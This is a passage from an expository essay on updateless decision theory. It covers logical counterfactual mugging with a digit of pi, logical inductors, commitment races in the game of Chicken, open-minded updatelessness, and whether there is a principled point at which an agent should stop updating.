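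Omega's forecast is also harder to make. With an ordinary coin, Omega can find out what an agent would do after tails by running the agent's program with the input that the coin landed tails. Nothing in the program contradicts that input, so the imagined situation is consistent even though it didn't happen.

Now suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know what the agent would have done if it had been even. Omega can run the program and tell it that the digit is even. But the program can calculate the digit itself. If it does, it will find that the digit is odd and conclude that Omega is lying or that it is in a simulation, so its response won't show what it would do if the digit really were even.

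To prevent this, Omega has to alter the calculation so that it also comes out even. But there is no principled way to identify which part of the program's computation works out this parity. The same routines for multiplying and dividing may also do the agent's accounts. If Omega changes only the last step, the program can still detect the error by using another formula for π. If Omega changes everything that could reveal the error, it is forecasting the behaviour of an agent with false arithmetic, which might do anything. FDT involves the same kind of impossible supposition, but about the agent's output rather than what the agent learns.

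The best policy depends on how Omega predicts an agent that can calculate the digit. Suppose an agent always calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega simulates this agent without altering its calculation, then when the digit is odd, the simulated agent finds that out, pays, and earns the real agent $10,000. When the digit is even, the real agent finds that out and keeps its $100. The policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. But if Omega works out what the agent would do *after calculating that the digit is even*, it will predict a refusal, and the policy is worth nothing. The problem doesn't specify which method Omega uses.

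*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* explains that ordinary suppositions can be vague in a similar way. To imagine that it rained on yesterday's picnic, we could put a cloud in the sky, but a cloud that came from nowhere would alarm people. To imagine that Mr Smith won the last election, we could change the final count, the votes, or what went on in the voters' heads, and each change would disturb something we meant to keep. Our concepts don't pick out a single physical change. But physics does allow at least one fairly well-defined kind of supposition, in which we rearrange some atoms and let the laws of nature determine what happens next. We have no similar way to work out how the rest of mathematics would differ if we changed one digit of π.

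### Treating a calculation as an observation

Perhaps the agent can treat uncertainty about the digit as ordinary uncertainty about its own reasoning, without imagining different mathematics. The digit could not have been different, but the calculation that came out even was an event in a brain or a machine, and such events can go wrong. A long calculation also relies on memories of earlier steps, which may be false. An agent that has found the digit to be even can therefore think that it may have made a mistake, and that it may be in a situation where the digit is really odd and its answer determines whether it gets $10,000.

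If e is the probability that the agent is in that situation, paying is better when 10,000 × e is more than 100 × (1 − e), or when e is above about 1%. An agent that has checked the digit with three different programs will usually put e far below that, so it should refuse. Whether to pay then depends on how unreliable the agent's arithmetic is, which is not what defenders of paying intended.

They can tell the agent to ignore the result of its calculation and keep e at one half. But then they have to describe the situation in which a reliable calculator gets the wrong answer. If the calculator has broken down, Omega is forecasting the behaviour of a broken machine, which may not act like a working one. If someone has tampered with the calculation, we again have to ask which part they altered.

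Several attempts to build agents that can ignore their own calculations use *logical inductors*, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them the longer they run. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a game in which an agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1 and a predictor, although much more powerful, does not. The agent can take 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. Planning to take the 5 in that case is worthwhile, but an agent that has already worked out that the bit is 0 will take the 10.

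*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried making the agent ignorant of which logical theory it was in. That doesn't make it ignorant of the results of calculations, since a digit of π is the same in any reasonable theory of arithmetic. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute for ignoring those results, but it requires an existing method for supposing that a mathematical fact is different.

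*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a more practical approach, which is to run a logical inductor for a short time, choose a policy using its rough probabilities, and let that policy determine how to use the results of a longer run. After a short run, the inductor still considers the trillionth digit of π equally likely to be odd or even, so the chosen policy can include paying. According to the post, this approach handles several problems but doesn't promise the insight a real solution would bring. It also leaves open how long the short run should be. The run has to end before the agent learns the digit, but after the agent knows enough to choose a sensible policy.

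### What ignorance costs

Soto argues that every piece of information presents an agent with this trade-off. If the agent lets its choices depend on the digit, it can do better wherever the digit is useful, but it loses the benefits of coordinating with its counterparts. It keeps those benefits only if it ignores the digit.

In simple cases, an agent can have both. If it knows that the digit will matter only if a quiz-show host asks for it, it can plan to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it when Omega asks for money. But agents seldom know in advance which situations they will face or how a piece of information will be useful.

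In the discussion of the post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the trade-off concerns which information the agent's actions should depend on. The agent has to use its prior to decide this, and the prior may be wrong.

The game of Chicken shows how harmful such an error can be. Two drivers head towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who plans to watch the other and swerve if necessary will never crash, but an opponent who foresees this will drive straight on. A driver committed to going straight makes such an opponent swerve. Even thinking about the opponent can be a disadvantage, since a driver who does so may conclude that yielding is wise. Each driver therefore has a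 reason to commit before thinking, but if both do, they crash. Soto is mainly concerned that advanced AI systems could enter a *commitment race* like this and fix their policies after very little thought.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't using what it learned.

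Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. These gamblers win enormously in a few cases and lose heavily in the rest, so more cautious gamblers tend to survive longer. But agents that always update may lose most of what they have to opponents who exploit them, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

Judging a policy by the original prior can also lose an agent money when no opponent makes threats. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) opens with a counterfactual mugging that repeats on a single coin toss. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 every day for 100 days. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 a day. Under the original prior, each payment adds $4,950 to the policy's expected value. After 100 payments, the agent has lost $10,000 and is no more likely to be rewarded than it was on the first day. If the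 first payment was right, so is the hundredth, because nothing that happens in between can change the prior. Many people who would pay once will find this hard to accept.

### Possibilities that nobody thought of

A prior can also omit possibilities that the agent has never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this case in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A *closed-minded* agent keeps its original policy when it thinks of a new possibility. An *open-minded* agent switches to the policy that is best under the prior it should have had at the outset, if it had thought of that possibility then.

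Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight, −1 if he drives straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and responds in his own interest, so if she would drive straight whatever he did, he swerves. Alice plans to drive straight. To her surprise, he drives straight at her, and she considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and drive straight regardless of her policy.

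What she does next depends on how likely she now thinks she should have considered a crazy predictor at the start.

| | Crazy predictor 5% likely | Crazy predictor 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Average if she always drives on | −0.5 | −5 |
| Average if she swerves when he drives on | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded Alice | Drives on | Drives on |
| Open-minded Alice | Drives on | Swerves |
| Alice who updates | Swerves | Swerves |

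The two policies are equally good when the probability is 10%. Open-minded Alice treats the fact that the predictor has driven on only as a reminder of something she had overlooked, not as evidence that he is crazy. In the 5% column, she therefore drives into someone who must be crazy, since a normal predictor would have swerved. This is the same kind of choice as taking the box with the bomb, so open-mindedness fills gaps in a prior but still leads to the choices that critics of updateless theories object to.

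Being open-minded also lets others exploit Alice. If a normal predictor knows that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he can drive on just to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 from him if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this sort of exploitation. They also define an agent that returns to its old policy whenever the revised one would let someone exploit the agent. In the 50% case, that agent drives on and averages −5. They prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit, which seems right here, because avoiding a small loss to a normal predictor isn't worth so many crashes.

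They leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior. One popular rule assigns some probability to the new possibility and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones the same. But discovering a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. For example, learning that a board game has a certain rule may change which of two familiar strategies looks more likely to win.

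A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* suggested that Alice could have prepared for surprises by giving some prior probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "everything I have thought of is wrong". The reply was that this might stop her from making a rash commitment, but she would still have to decide what to do once she had thought of a specific possibility, such as a crazy predictor. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary probability theory can handle new possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that it can and that the usual case against catch-alls fails. Even if that is correct, Alice still has to decide how much of the catch-all's probability to assign to crazy predictors, and whether to judge her policy from that earlier point of view at all.

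### Is there a principled place to stop?

Both extremes are unattractive. An agent that never updates relies entirely on what it believed when it knew least, and one that always updates is left in the desert by the driver. Many theories lie in between, but Soto notes that they don't form a single scale. One theory might ignore the results of coin tosses but not of calculations, and another might do the reverse.

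One reader of Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would still pay the driver, and it would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. If the payment depended on a digit of π instead, the agent would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit. The reader accepted this because such cases seem rare, and an agent that expected one could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent to pay.

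One of Soto's two objections was that there may be no sharp line between calculation and observation, since the philosopher W. V. Quine and others have denied that we can cleanly separate truths of logic from truths about the world. The reader answered that the line is clear enough for a program, which gets observations through an input channel and does its calculations internally. That seems correct, but it puts the line in an odd place. An agent that looks up the digit online has observed it and should pay, while an agent that calculates it should refuse, even though both know the same fact and paying costs each of them $100.

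Soto also objected that situations like the one with the digit may be common in bargaining, where each side reasons about the other. An agent that always acts on its latest reasoning may keep yielding to agents that don't. He doesn't expect a simple rule for which information to use, and thinks the answer will depend on an agent's uncertain beliefs about how others behave.

Another possible stopping point is the moment at which the agent decides to become updateless, which Macé and colleagues take as their starting time. This choice isn't arbitrary, because the agent makes the decision using the best judgement it has at the time. Like a general commitment, though, it gives the agent no reason to pay if it already knew the result of the toss at that moment. It is also unclear why the agent should keep that starting time. It preferred its judgement at that moment to its earlier judgements because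 it knew more, and for the same reason it will prefer tomorrow's judgement to today's. But if it moves the starting time forward every day, it is updating again.
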